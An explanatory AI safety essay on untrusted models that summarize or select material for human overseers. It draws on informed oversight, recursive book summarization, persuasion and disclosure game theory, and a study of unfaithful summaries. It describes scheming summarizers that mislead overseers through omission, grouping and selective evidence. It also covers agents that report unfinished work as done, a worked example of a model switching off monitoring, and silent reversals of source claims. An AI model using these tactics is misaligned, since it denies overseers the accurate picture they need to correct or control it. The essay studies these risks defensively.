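# Untrusted AI models as summarizers and navigators for human overseers

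## Why would a human overseer let an AI decide what to look at?

In research on AI safety, an overseer is a person who must approve, reject or correct something with limited time and expertise. That thing is often far too large to read, such as a code base, a research programme or several weeks of an AI agent's activity log. The overseer then relies on an AI model to go through the raw content, meaning the content before any model has selected from it or described it, and pass on something short enough for a person to take in. The overseer's verdict depends on what the model passes on, so if the model is careless, has learned to please, or pursues aims of its own, the verdict can be wrong even when the overseer reads every word they receive.

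A human overseer might let an AI model decide what to look at because the model can go through every record and the overseer doesn't have time to. AI agents that spend some months studying whether a new model is safe to release might produce 10,000 research records, such as experiment logs, tables of results and short write-ups. If each record takes six minutes to read, the whole archive takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. An overseer with ten hours could read only 100 records, with no time left to think about them. Even reading an index with one line per record would take almost fourteen hours, at five seconds a line. The overseer could draw 100 records at random without any model's help, but would then probably miss anything that only a handful of records contain.

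### Three roles

A summarizer condenses material into a text short enough for the overseer to read. In the simplest case, people wrote the material without the summarizer's help. The originals remain available, so anyone with enough time can compare them with the summary.

An overseer has more reason to doubt a model that is describing its own work. An agent that ran 400 of the experiments in the archive may also write the work report, which describes what it did and how the experiments went. The report will probably omit whatever the agent overlooked while working. The agent may also have learned in training that reporting success gets a higher score than reporting failure.

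A navigator chooses which parts of the raw content the overseer sees, and in what order, but may write nothing itself. Even if the overseer reads 100 complete, unaltered records, what they learn depends on which records the navigator chose. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss this role in automated safety research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. They worry that findings overlap: if ten papers that each suggest a model is safe all rest on the same shaky assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would. Having an agent select a few key papers would avoid the need to weigh this overlap, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people must then trust the agent's judgement about which papers matter.

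One model can easily hold all three roles. For instance, the agent that ran the experiments might also summarize the archive and link to five records "for details".

Letting an AI decide what people look at is already routine in some settings. Leading models reason at length before they answer, and developers who build on them see a summary of that reasoning or nothing. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer documentation page, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A different model writes the summary, and on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 the summary is hidden unless the developer asks for it. Anthropic's stated reason for withholding the raw reasoning is to prevent misuse, not to save developers reading time. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text either, but its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* mentions access to summaries. Google's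 *Gemini thinking* describes similar "thought summaries". AI summaries are also used to monitor for abuse. Anthropic has a method that summarizes individual interactions with its models and then summarizes the summaries, which helps human reviewers decide what to read. *Clio* (2024) presents a related platform that surfaces usage patterns across millions of conversations without a human reviewer reading the raw text, partly for privacy. As of August 2026, an automated filter behind the monitors for Anthropic's internal agents picked out about 50 runs a week for researchers to read.

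### Where the problem came from

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano posed the problem in the 2010s as part of a larger programme. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* describes the hope behind that programme as building agents that do only what their human supervisors would want them to do. IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's family of training methods. A person trains a somewhat stronger agent with the help of many calls to the current one, and then the process repeats.

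Christiano saw that a long-lived agent must decide what to store and in what form, and that efficient forms will generally be unreadable to people. He started with the simple case of a picture. An encoder E turns the picture x into a code, and a decoder D turns the code back into a picture, x′ = D(E(x)). The overseer cannot read the code but can compare x with x′ and judge whether the reconstruction is good. Training on those judgements produces a code that drops whatever the overseer does not expect to need. The same method applies to operations on codes. If an agent applies an operation f to a code z, say to turn a winter scene into a summer one, the overseer compares the decoded "before", D(z), with the decoded "after", D(f(z)).

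For larger objects, Christiano built messages from simple pieces, such as snippets of English that a person can understand in five seconds. Each message has one snippet as its head and a list of further messages that the head can refer to. Christiano capped a message at 1,000 snippets, including those in all the messages nested inside it. A person who can call the current agent many times can handle such a message without reading all of it. The person and agent then train a new encoder that compresses a whole message into one symbol of a denser language, and a stronger agent learns to work in that language. In the next round, up to 1,000 of these symbols make a message, and another encoder compresses that message into one symbol of an even denser language.

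Unpacking one second-level symbol can produce as many as 1,000 first-level symbols, and each of those can expand into as many as 1,000 snippets of English, for a total of up to a million snippets. A person who spent five seconds on each would need nearly 1,400 hours to read a million of them, longer than it would take to read the whole archive of 10,000 records.

Nobody in this scheme reads the million snippets. Judges check one level at a time, with help from the agent one level down, and every encoder loses some information. The loss is harmless only if the judges at each level can tell which details will matter later. Christiano said it was completely unclear whether the proposal was realistic, and concluded only that this kind of training faces no inherent philosophical obstacle.

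Even when the overseer can read the material, they still have to reward the agent correctly, a problem Christiano named informed oversight. In Arbital's *Informed oversight*, agent A produces an output y and overseer B gives it a reward B(y), but B actually cares about U(y). The arrangement works if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means roughly that A cannot predict where B's estimate goes wrong. If A can predict the errors, it does better by producing outputs that B overrates. An overseer who knows less than the agent about how an output was produced is vulnerable to this, even if the overseer is more intelligent. Christiano's example was an agent asked to produce original art. An overseer with excellent taste may still mistake a copy for an original if they have never seen the source. The overseer can check which reference pictures the agent used if it looked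 them up in an external memory, but has no such list if the agent absorbed them in training.

One remedy Christiano raised was to reward the agent for an informative explanation as well as for the action itself. Saunders writes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the difficulty arises when a good explanation lowers the overseer's evaluation of the action. The agent then gains reward for the explanation but loses reward for the action, so being honest may not earn it more overall. Work reports have the same weakness, since an honest account of a botched experiment lowers the mark for the experiment.

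OpenAI put part of this programme into practice with novels, and its *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) called the project the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) reports that labelers needed over 12 hours on average to read a book, plus more than an hour to summarize it. (Reading the archive of 10,000 records would take about as long as reading eighty novels.) So the researchers split the task into steps that a person could judge in minutes. They cut each book into some 200 passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarize each one. The model then summarized those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated the process until one summary covered the book.

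The labelers, however, judged each summary only against its direct input. Above the lowest level, that input was a set of model-written summaries, and the labelers did not go back to the book. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labelers consult the original when the summaries looked contradictory or confusing. They put this off because their models could take in little text at once and because it would have complicated both the software and the labelers' task.

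For the final test, people did read the whole books, with two readers for each of 40 popular titles from 2020. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries earned 6 out of 7 and just over 15% earned 5, but the average was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than any of the individual steps. Each step could look acceptable to a labeler who saw only what the model had seen, while errors accumulated from one level to the next.

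A reader can use a tree of summaries to trace a stated fact back to its passage, but not to find something that every summary omits. Wu and colleagues describe how a book's summary can miss a main theme, such as a slow build-up of love or resentment, because each detail that contributes to it is too minor for a chapter summary. A safety problem spread thinly over 300 research records could be lost in the same way. GPT-3 is long out of date, and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but an overseer who checks summaries against other summaries is in the same position as those labelers.

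### Why the most capable model gets the job

An overseer would prefer to hand the reading to a trusted model, one that its developers judge very unlikely to deceive its overseers on purpose. Developers usually base that judgement on the model being too weak to deceive well. An untrusted model is one that might pursue aims its overseers do not share. The most capable model available is normally untrusted, because nobody can yet rule this out.

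A model trusted because it is too weak to sustain a deception across 10,000 records will probably also fail to notice that a dozen of them undermine the main result. The task is harder because the strongest agents wrote the archive. Bowkis and colleagues expect such agents to produce research faster than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure to hurry, and they say some of the arguments may rest on concepts that humans do not have. In the later stages of the research programme they sketch, agents increasingly assemble the safety assessments themselves, and the human researchers review the work much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant.

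Refusing to use the strong model also has drawbacks. Christiano once gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and justifies it with physics that nobody can follow. The people in charge can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do. An overseer who accepts only what a weak model can explain faces a milder form of the same choice, and refusing will put a company at a disadvantage if it is racing against others.

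### Error, slant and scheming

If the strong model's summary of the archive is misleading, the cause may be a simple error. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. OpenAI's summarizer, which saw only the passage, wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The mistake served no purpose, and better context would have prevented it. Unintended errors can still be hard to catch when they are unlike the ones people make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for deceptive behaviour as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer may not think to look for it.

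A model can also learn a slant in training. When people grade its output, they penalise only the errors they notice, so training removes those and leaves the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure, and they conclude that the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If graders have tended to prefer tidy, confident summaries, the model will tend to leave out records that complicate the picture, even without intending to. Similarly, agents that were rewarded in training for finished work sometimes report unfinished work as done.

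Scheming involves intent. Bowkis and colleagues use the word for an agent that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which is broader than using it only for models that behave well in training in order to gain power later. A scheming summarizer would choose what to omit based on how the omission would affect the overseer's decision, and would allow for any checks it expected. A toy study reported encouraging results for research summaries, but with the caveat that summaries do not help if the summarizer schemes.

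In all three cases, the overseer of the archive sees a summary with an important record missing. The cases differ in how well past performance predicts future performance. Honest errors should turn up in routine tests about as often as they occur in use. A slant is consistent, so someone who has the raw content and looks for the right thing can measure it. A schemer can summarize faithfully for months, then leave out a record to change a particular decision.

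## How can a selected or summarized view mislead without stating a falsehood?

A summarizer can give an overseer a false belief using only true sentences, through what it leaves out, what it puts first and how it groups results. A navigator can do much the same without writing anything. Checking each sentence against its source, the most natural safeguard, will miss many of these distortions.

### What a summarizer controls

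| What the summarizer controls | How this can distort the picture | What the overseer would have to read to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Leaving out a record that would change the decision | The records that the summary doesn't mention, possibly all of them |
| Wording and certainty | Describing a clear result as a possible one, or the reverse | The record behind each sentence |
| Order | Placing an important record after the point where the overseer's time runs out | The whole summary, or the navigator's whole queue |
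| Level of detail | Giving a page to a minor result and a clause to a major one | The records behind the shortest passages |
| Grouping | Averaging an alarming batch of results with many harmless ones | The results of each batch separately, with the conditions of each test |
| Coverage claims | Saying "I searched every record" after a keyword search | A log, from outside the model, of what it opened |
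| Answers to follow-up questions | Answering the literal question and nothing more | The records behind the answer, and those that a broader question would bring in |

If a summary links each sentence to its source, an overseer can check a sentence's wording by reading only one record. To check for omissions, the overseer may have to read the entire archive, because the summary doesn't link to records it leaves out.

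Claims about which records the summarizer read are even harder to check, because the records themselves don't show which ones it opened. Even an outside log shows only that a file passed through the model, not that the model took in what mattered. Follow-up questions help with topics the overseer thinks to raise, but the summary has already influenced what the overseer thinks to ask.

### How one finding can vanish from 10,000 records

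Suppose 2,000 of the records describe test runs of the new model. The agents started every run with a monitoring tool on, and in 12 runs the model switched it off. All 12 come from a batch of 40 long tasks in which the model had administrator access. The agents had set up this batch to measure skill rather than obedience. Disabling monitoring in 30% of such runs is a serious problem if the company plans to give the model administrator access.

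The overseer receives this summary:

> I searched all 10,000 records. Monitoring stayed on throughout 99.4% of the 2,000 test runs. No test designed to detect sabotage found any. A few long runs have incomplete monitoring logs.

Every sentence in the summary is true. It misleads mainly by grouping the 12 runs with a larger set, since 12 out of 40 is 30% but 12 out of 2,000 is only 0.6%. The sentence about sabotage is true because the 12 runs were tests of skill. The last sentence mentions a symptom but not its cause. If the overseer asks why the logs are incomplete, the summarizer can truthfully answer that the monitoring tool stopped before the runs ended.

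At six minutes a record, reading all 2,000 runs would take the overseer 200 hours. Reading the batch of 40 would take only four hours, but the summary doesn't identify that batch. A navigator could have the same effect by choosing 100 complete, unaltered records from the other 1,960 runs.

Simple error, a learned slant or scheming could each produce this paragraph, and the overseer can't tell from the text which of them did.

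If the summarizer also ran the experiments, even the complete archive can mislead. *Selected Facts* (Antic and Chakraborty, 2022) describes how General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, denied reports in 1945 of lingering illness in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He had ordered studies with Geiger counters, which found negligible radioactive fallout at the bomb sites, and press coverage declined. The likely cause of the illness was gamma radiation, which needed more elaborate tests to detect. Someone who checked every measurement in the studies would have found nothing wrong, because the studies did not include those tests.

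### What a suspicious reader can infer

An overseer who expects selective reporting can also learn from what is missing. Economists study this as a game between a sender, who has information and favours a particular decision, and a receiver, who makes the decision. Around 1980 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that, under certain conditions, a suspicious receiver learns everything relevant that the sender knows, a result called unraveling.

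Suppose a project has a safety score of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and the overseer considers all five equally likely. The summarizer has access to the score, and its goal is to get the project approved, so it benefits if the overseer's estimate is higher. It can attach a record that proves the score or leave the score out, but it can't forge a record.

If summarizers never disclosed the score, the overseer would estimate it at the average, 50. A summarizer with a score of 75 or 100 would then do better by attaching the proof. Once those summarizers disclose, silence can only mean 0, 25 or 50, which average 25, so a summarizer with a 50 gains by disclosing too. That leaves 0 and 25, which average 12.5, so a summarizer with a 25 also discloses. Only 0 remains, so the overseer can read silence as a score of 0.

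Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a more general proof and credits Grossman with essentially the same argument. A salesman has some data x about a product of unknown quality θ, and can conceal data but not misreport them. Write r(x) for the salesman's report. The salesman can always disclose everything, so will never choose a report that leaves the buyer with a lower estimate than the full data would. For every possible x, therefore:

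E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)]

The left side is the expected quality given all the data, and the right side is the buyer's estimate after the report. A rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so both sides have the same average over all possible data. If the right side were ever larger, its average would be larger too. The two sides must therefore be equal, so the salesman hides nothing that matters to the purchase.

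### Why the argument fails for a large archive

The proof assumes that the sender can't forge evidence, and that presenting and checking evidence takes no effort or expense. It also assumes that the receiver knows the sender has the information and which decision the sender favours. Milgrom points out that the buyer must also be able, in effect, to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An overseer can make forgery difficult by insisting on links to original records that the summarizer can't edit, but the other assumptions are much harder to satisfy.

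The summarizer may not have the information. Escudé (2024), in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, traces the study of this problem to work by Dye in 1985 and by Jung and Kwon in 1988. In the example with five scores, suppose there is a 50% chance that the summarizer never came across the score. Silence can now be innocent. If summarizers that find a 0 or a 25 keep quiet, the overseer's best estimate after silence is:

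(0.5 × 50 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 25) / (0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) ≈ 39

A summarizer that never lies can still mislead by staying silent. Suppose it wants the overseer's estimate of a score to be as high as possible. The score is equally likely to be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, and there is a 50% chance that the summarizer doesn't find it. The overseer can't tell whether a silent summarizer failed to find the score or is hiding it, so the overseer estimates about 39. The summarizer therefore hides a score of 0 or 25 and discloses anything higher. Even if the chance of not finding the score is only 10%, the summarizer hides a 0, and the overseer estimates it at about 18. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* similarly finds that a seller whose product tests are sometimes inconclusive always withholds some information in equilibrium.

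If a weak model leaves out the 12 runs, it may well have missed them. That explanation is less likely for a model that reliably finds such things, so the same omission is more suspicious. But the overseer has to know about the runs to notice that they were left out.

A second difficulty is that the overseer may not know what the summarizer could have disclosed. Someone buying a used car knows that it has a mileage and will notice if the seller doesn't mention it, but an overseer who has never heard of the batch of 40 runs won't notice that the summary omits it. Milgrom suggested modeling this by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but did not pursue it. An overseer can notice some omissions by fixing a list of questions in advance, such as what the highest failure rate in any batch was, and treating a blank or vague answer as a warning. This works only for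 problems that the overseer thought of beforehand.

When a summary has a length limit, any omission could be innocent. A summarizer with room for 100 of the 10,000 records has to leave out 99% of them, so an overseer who assumed the worst about each omitted record would reject every archive. Milgrom analysed a version of the sales game in which the buyer can take in only k out of N observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. If the worst of the 100 records shown scores 98 out of 100, the overseer can conclude that the other 9,900 score 98 or less, but can infer almost nothing about whether 12 of them are alarming. Milgrom's buyer can still learn about the overall quality, because the model treats all the observations as independent draws from one distribution. Twelve failures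 with a common cause aren't independent, and the best 100 records would look the same with or without them.

A salesman always wants to sell more, but an untrusted summarizer could favour releasing one system and rejecting another. An overseer who doesn't know which decision the summarizer favours can't tell whether an omitted record would have been good news or bad.

Even a summarizer that reports everything it knows can mislead by choosing what to find out. In Escudé's model, a sender gathers information in secret and can misreport the results only within limits. As long as the sender can prove at least some good news, the receiver learns exactly what the sender learned. The sender still influences the decision by choosing to stay ignorant of some things. A research agent could do the same by not running the test that would settle the question.

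Escudé also shows that when there are two possible states, good and bad, the receiver does best if conclusive proof of the good state can be verified and anything weaker cannot. The sender then has a reason to investigate fully, and reports what it finds. In this model, information is free and certainty is possible. Neither is usually true in safety research, so an overseer who insisted on conclusive proof might never approve anything.

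### How a sender can win 60% of the time with a 30% case

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2009) shows how much a sender can gain by choosing what evidence to produce, even when the receiver is fully rational. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but must report the full outcome honestly.

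If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below 50%. A perfect investigation leads to convictions for the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the result points to guilt, the probability that the defendant is guilty is:

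(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 defendants out of 100 while knowing that only 30 are guilty. The judge also knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible. Ignoring the result and acquitting everyone would give 70 correct verdicts. Following the investigation also gives 70, from 30 convictions and 40 acquittals, so only the prosecutor benefits from it.

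The same numbers apply to an overseer who reviews 100 research projects, of which 30 are sound, and approves any that is at least 50% likely to be sound. A summarizer biased towards approval could report the results of a test that all 30 sound projects pass, along with 30 of the 70 flawed ones. The overseer would then approve all 60 projects that passed, and half of them would be flawed, even though every reported pass was true.

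An overseer who demands stronger evidence before approving a project is harder to exploit. If a share p of the projects is sound, and the overseer approves only when the probability of soundness is at least t, where t is higher than p, the sender can win approval for at most a share p/t of the projects. With p at 30% and t at 90%, the sender can win approval for at most 33 projects in 100, about three of them flawed.

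### Whether a deployed model has a fixed policy

The figure of 60% depends on what economists call commitment. The prosecutor has to choose an investigation before seeing the result, the judge has to know what the investigation was, and the prosecutor can't hide the outcome. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, use the same example to show how much commitment matters. If the prosecutor can say anything regardless of the facts, the judge ignores it and convicts nobody. If the prosecutor can commit, but only to a rule without randomness, all innocent defendants have to get the same result. The prosecutor can then do no better than a perfect investigation, which gives a 30% conviction rate.

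In *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, Kamenica (2019) discusses what can justify the assumption in practice. American prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused. Schools grade many students under a publicly known policy, and a sender who deals with many receivers over time may have a reputation to protect. A deployed summarizer most resembles the school because, as long as its weights and instructions stay the same, it is a fixed rule, possibly with some randomness, for turning archives into summaries. Unlike a judge dealing with a prosecutor, developers can run the summarizer on thousands of archives with known flaws and measure how often a project that "passed" is actually sound.

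The comparison fails if the model can tell a test archive from a real one. Its rule may still be fixed, but the developers have measured only the part that applies to tests. Their measurements also go out of date when they update the model or change its instructions. A deployed model therefore comes close to satisfying the commitment assumption only if its behaviour in tests carries over to real use, which is in doubt for an untrusted model.

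If the measurements carry over, they favour the overseer. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor chooses the investigation, whereas a developer can reject a summarizer whose passes are right only half the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their method works for any objective, so it could also identify the policy that is best for society.

A summarizer that followed the prosecutor's strategy would also show a detectable pattern. Kamenica and Lin prove that, outside special cases, a sender benefits from commitment only if it also benefits from randomness. For a school, that means grading students differently even when they are alike in every relevant way. A summarizer that passes 3/7 of flawed projects would have to pass some projects and fail others with the same flaw. Developers could test for this by planting the same flaw in many archives, although an unbiased but erratic summarizer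 would produce the same pattern.

Counting how often a summarizer passes projects is a much weaker check. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, consider a used-car seller with the same numbers as the prosecutor. Thirty percent of the cars are good, buyers want at least a 50% chance of a good one, and the seller's best policy is to pass 60%. Buyers can see the overall share of passes but not how the seller assigns them. The seller would rather keep the good cars, so out of 100 cars, the seller could fail all 30 good ones and pass 60 of the 70 bad ones. The share of passes is still 60%, but every car that passes is bad. Buyers who foresee this won't buy.

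Lin and Liu contrast the car seller with a school that wants jobs for all its students but gains more from placing the able ones. The school therefore has no reason to recommend weaker students in place of able ones. A sender that cares only about the decision, and not the facts behind it, has no reason to make such a swap either. A summarizer with a learned slant towards approval likewise gains nothing by passing flawed projects in place of sound ones. A scheming summarizer that wants one dangerous project approved does gain from a swap, and overseers can't detect the swap from the pass rate because the rate stays the same.

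Research agents may also run extra experiments and report only the favorable results. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who commits to one public test but can run more in private. In their two examples from the drug industry, Merck delayed releasing data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems, and GSK concealed trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. They also cite a study of 4,209 trials that had to submit results to the US regulator in 2018 and 2019. Only about 41% did so within the required year.

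Private tests don't change the prosecutor's 60% conviction rate, because the judge either convicts already or is certain of innocence. They matter when the receiver has an intermediate option. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the receiver chooses between actions worth 0, 2 and 3 to the sender, and picks the middle one when the state has a 50% chance of being good. The sender can then run a decisive test in private and publish the result only if it is good, hoping to get 3 instead of 2. A receiver who suspects this will trust the sender less if no further result appears. If the receiver is uncertain enough about how many tests the sender can run, the sender ends up worse off than if it could have promised to stop after the first test.

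The problem disappears if the receiver knows the maximum number of extra tests, because the sender can then account for them all. An overseer who controls the agents' computing budget and has an independent count of their runs comes fairly close to knowing that maximum.

### Short summaries and single facts

Shortening a summary to a verdict doesn't make the sender less persuasive when the only question is whether a project is sound. The prosecutor needs just two messages, "guilty" and "innocent", to win 60% of cases.

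With more than two kinds of case, the number of messages matters. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (Aybas and Turkel, 2021) gives the example of a politician who shows online ads to voters. Of these voters, 65% are opposed to the politician's views, 10% are weakly aligned and 25% are strongly aligned. They don't know the politician's views, but learn about them from which ad they see. They click on the ad if they are at least two-thirds sure of a weak match, and donate if they are at least two-thirds sure of a strong one. The politician values both responses equally.

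With three different ads, the politician gets clicks from 15% of voters and donations from 37.5%, so 52.5% respond. A third of them, or 17.5% of all voters, are opposed. With the same numbers but only two ads, at most 37.5% of voters respond, and at most 12.5% of all voters are opposed people who respond. Aybas and Turkel prove that extra messages never hurt the sender, but that the receiver is sometimes better off with fewer. Asking an untrusted summarizer for a more nuanced verdict can therefore give it more ways to persuade, though if the summarizer is honest, a shorter verdict only loses detail.

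Requiring evidence for the verdict may not help much if the summarizer chooses the evidence. Antic and Chakraborty analyse a sender who must reveal a minimum number of true facts but can choose which ones. In an adaptation of one of their examples, a project has a robustness score of 0, 1 or 2 and an honesty score of 0 or 1, with all six combinations equally likely. The overseer wants to approve a project only if its scores total at least 2, as they do in three of the combinations. The summarizer wants every project approved unless both scores are zero. It must reveal at least one score, and the overseer approves if the project is at least 50% likely to have a total of at least 2.

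| Robustness | Honesty | Does the project deserve approval? | What the summarizer reveals | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No | Both scores | Reject |
| 0 | 1 | No | Honesty is 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 0 | No | Robustness is 1 | Approve |
| 1 | 1 | Yes | Robustness is 1 | Approve |
| 2 | 0 | Yes | Both scores | Approve |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | Honesty is 1 | Approve |

An overseer who sees only an honesty score of 1 knows that the robustness score is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and approves. The same happens when the overseer sees only a robustness score of 1. The summarizer gets the decision it favours in all six cases, although every fact it reveals is true and the overseer knows its strategy. It therefore has no reason to depart from that strategy, so it doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

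The trick works because each undeserving project shares a score with a different deserving one. Antic and Chakraborty prove that, when all cases are equally likely, the sender can always get its way if and only if such a pairing exists. Requiring the sender to show more facts makes pairs harder to find, and an overseer who sees both scores can't be misled. But an archive of 10,000 records contains so many facts that a dangerous project will probably share a few of them with a safe one.

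In Milgrom and Roberts's *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the receiver can consult rival senders, and in Glazer and Rubinstein's work, the listener can choose a fact to verify. The overseer in this example can do neither, but can still restrict the summarizer's choice. Antic and Chakraborty describe a 1989 result by Fishman and Hagerty about a sender who has several pass-or-fail test results and can reveal only one. The receiver can benefit from putting the tests in an arbitrary order beforehand and assuming that every test before the revealed one was a failure.

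Suppose a project has a 50% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the summarizer can choose which result to show, it can show a pass for 31 projects out of 32, so a single pass means almost nothing. If the tests have a fixed order, a summarizer that reveals a pass on the fourth test in effect discloses three failures, and it has every reason to reveal the earliest pass it can. A fixed order only helps if the overseer knows in advance which tests exist, so it would not have uncovered the batch of 40 runs.

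## Do current models summarize other people's documents faithfully?

When a document is short and uncontroversial, models nearly always report its main point correctly. They do worse when they disbelieve or disapprove of the content, and they often leave out information an expert reader would want. None of the studies behind these findings tests a model that is trying to mislead, so their error rates suggest what to expect only from careless, slanted or over-cautious summarizers.

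### Documents the model disagrees with

A summary is faithful if it reports what its source says, whether or not the source is true. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models are less faithful to claims they disagree with. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents averaging 264 words. Each document announces the conclusion of a large research study in official-sounding prose, and the two in a pair differ only in that conclusion. In one pair, the first document recommends that infants sleep on their backs and the second that they sleep on their stomachs. The model has to summarize each document in one sentence.

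Of the pairs, 386 concern safety topics, such as health misinformation and stereotypes about social groups. Another 248 concern facts and mathematics, where one document gives the correct answer and the other contains an error. The remaining 306 concern contested questions on which the researchers expected models to have no firm belief, such as whether the multiverse is a scientific hypothesis.

The researchers call a document "confirming" if the model agrees with its claim and "opposing" if it doesn't. Their main measure is the difference in faithfulness between the two:

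gap = (% of confirming documents summarized faithfully) − (% of opposing documents summarized faithfully)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized 99.0% of the documents that confirmed its own view and 66.7% of those that opposed it, a gap of 32.3 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean that the model's view made no difference to its faithfulness.

The researchers calculated these percentages by sorting every output into one of eight behaviours. The last column below adds what each behaviour would mean for an overseer who sees only the summary.

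| Behaviour | What the model writes | Faithful? | Can the overseer tell that something is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful report | The claim, at its original strength | Yes | Nothing is wrong |
| Transparent disclaimer | The claim, with a separate note that it may be false | Yes | Nothing is wrong |
| Hedging | "Claims" or "suggests" where the source has "confirmed" | No | Probably not |
| Editorial labeling | Words such as "falsely" that aren't in the source | No | Sometimes |
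| Appended correction | The claim, followed by a correction | No | Usually |
| Interpretive reframing | A description of the source as satire, fiction or a hypothetical | No | Sometimes |
| Refusal | No summary | No | Yes |
| Silent reversal | The opposite of the claim, presented as the source's conclusion | No | No |

Zahraei and colleagues tested 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model, sometimes from different stages of its training. Nineteen were open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the others were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Every checkpoint summarized at least 94.5% of confirming documents faithfully, so they were all capable of the task. They also all had a positive gap, from 3.8 points for a version of Tulu 3 trained without safety data to 32.3 points for Claude. The average gap was 30.7 points on safety topics, 16.8 on facts and mathematics,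 and about zero on contested questions.

Larger models usually had larger gaps than smaller models in the same family. Llama 3.1's gap was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. The researchers suggest that larger models hold firmer beliefs and are better at detecting conflicts with them. But an early checkpoint of Tulu 3 had a slightly smaller gap at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion, and DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than any of these models, had a gap of only 15.8 points.

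### How preference training hides the changes

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further in stages. It first learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it then learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Some models go through a last stage that rewards correct answers to problems a computer can check. Four of the open-weight models had checkpoints from all three stages, and their gaps, in percentage points, were:

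| Model | After imitation | After preference training | After the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference training also made the changes harder to notice. On opposing documents about safety topics, silent reversals by Tulu 3 70B rose from 6.2% of outputs to 46.9%, while faithful outputs fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. These runs began with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Without it, silent reversals rose from 3.9% to 27.2%, and the model was more likely to add words such as "falsely". The exact rate therefore depends on the prompt, but the increase was large in both cases.

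Zahraei and colleagues propose that preference data teach this behaviour by marking faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. To test the role of safety data, they trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with and without it. After preference training, removing the data cut the gap on safety topics from 40.4 points to 32.9, while the gap on facts and mathematics grew from 20.8 points to 25.0. The researchers call safety training a primary driver of the problem, but more than four-fifths of the gap on safety topics remained without the safety data.

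The Tulu 3 reward model scores answers according to learned preferences. Given one faithful and one unfaithful answer written from templates, it scored the faithful one higher in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics. For documents with plain factual errors, it did so in only 23.1% of pairs, so it usually scored answers that corrected the error above answers that reported what the document said. When models had written the answers, it showed no significant preference on safety topics.

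Different preference data can reduce the gap. The researchers repeated this stage for Tulu 3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the faithful summary was marked as better, and the gap fell from 21.6 points to 10.7. They didn't measure whether the retrained model became less safe or less capable.

### Asking for reasoning, or for faithfulness

Asking models to reason in writing before summarizing widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. For Llama 3.1 70B, it grew from 26.1 points to 40.7. The gap narrowed in the four Tulu 3 checkpoints that had been through preference training. In the 70-billion-parameter checkpoint from right after that stage, silent reversals on safety topics fell from 46.9% to 22.3%. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that reasoning strengthens a model's tendency to override its source, but these Tulu 3 checkpoints are exceptions.

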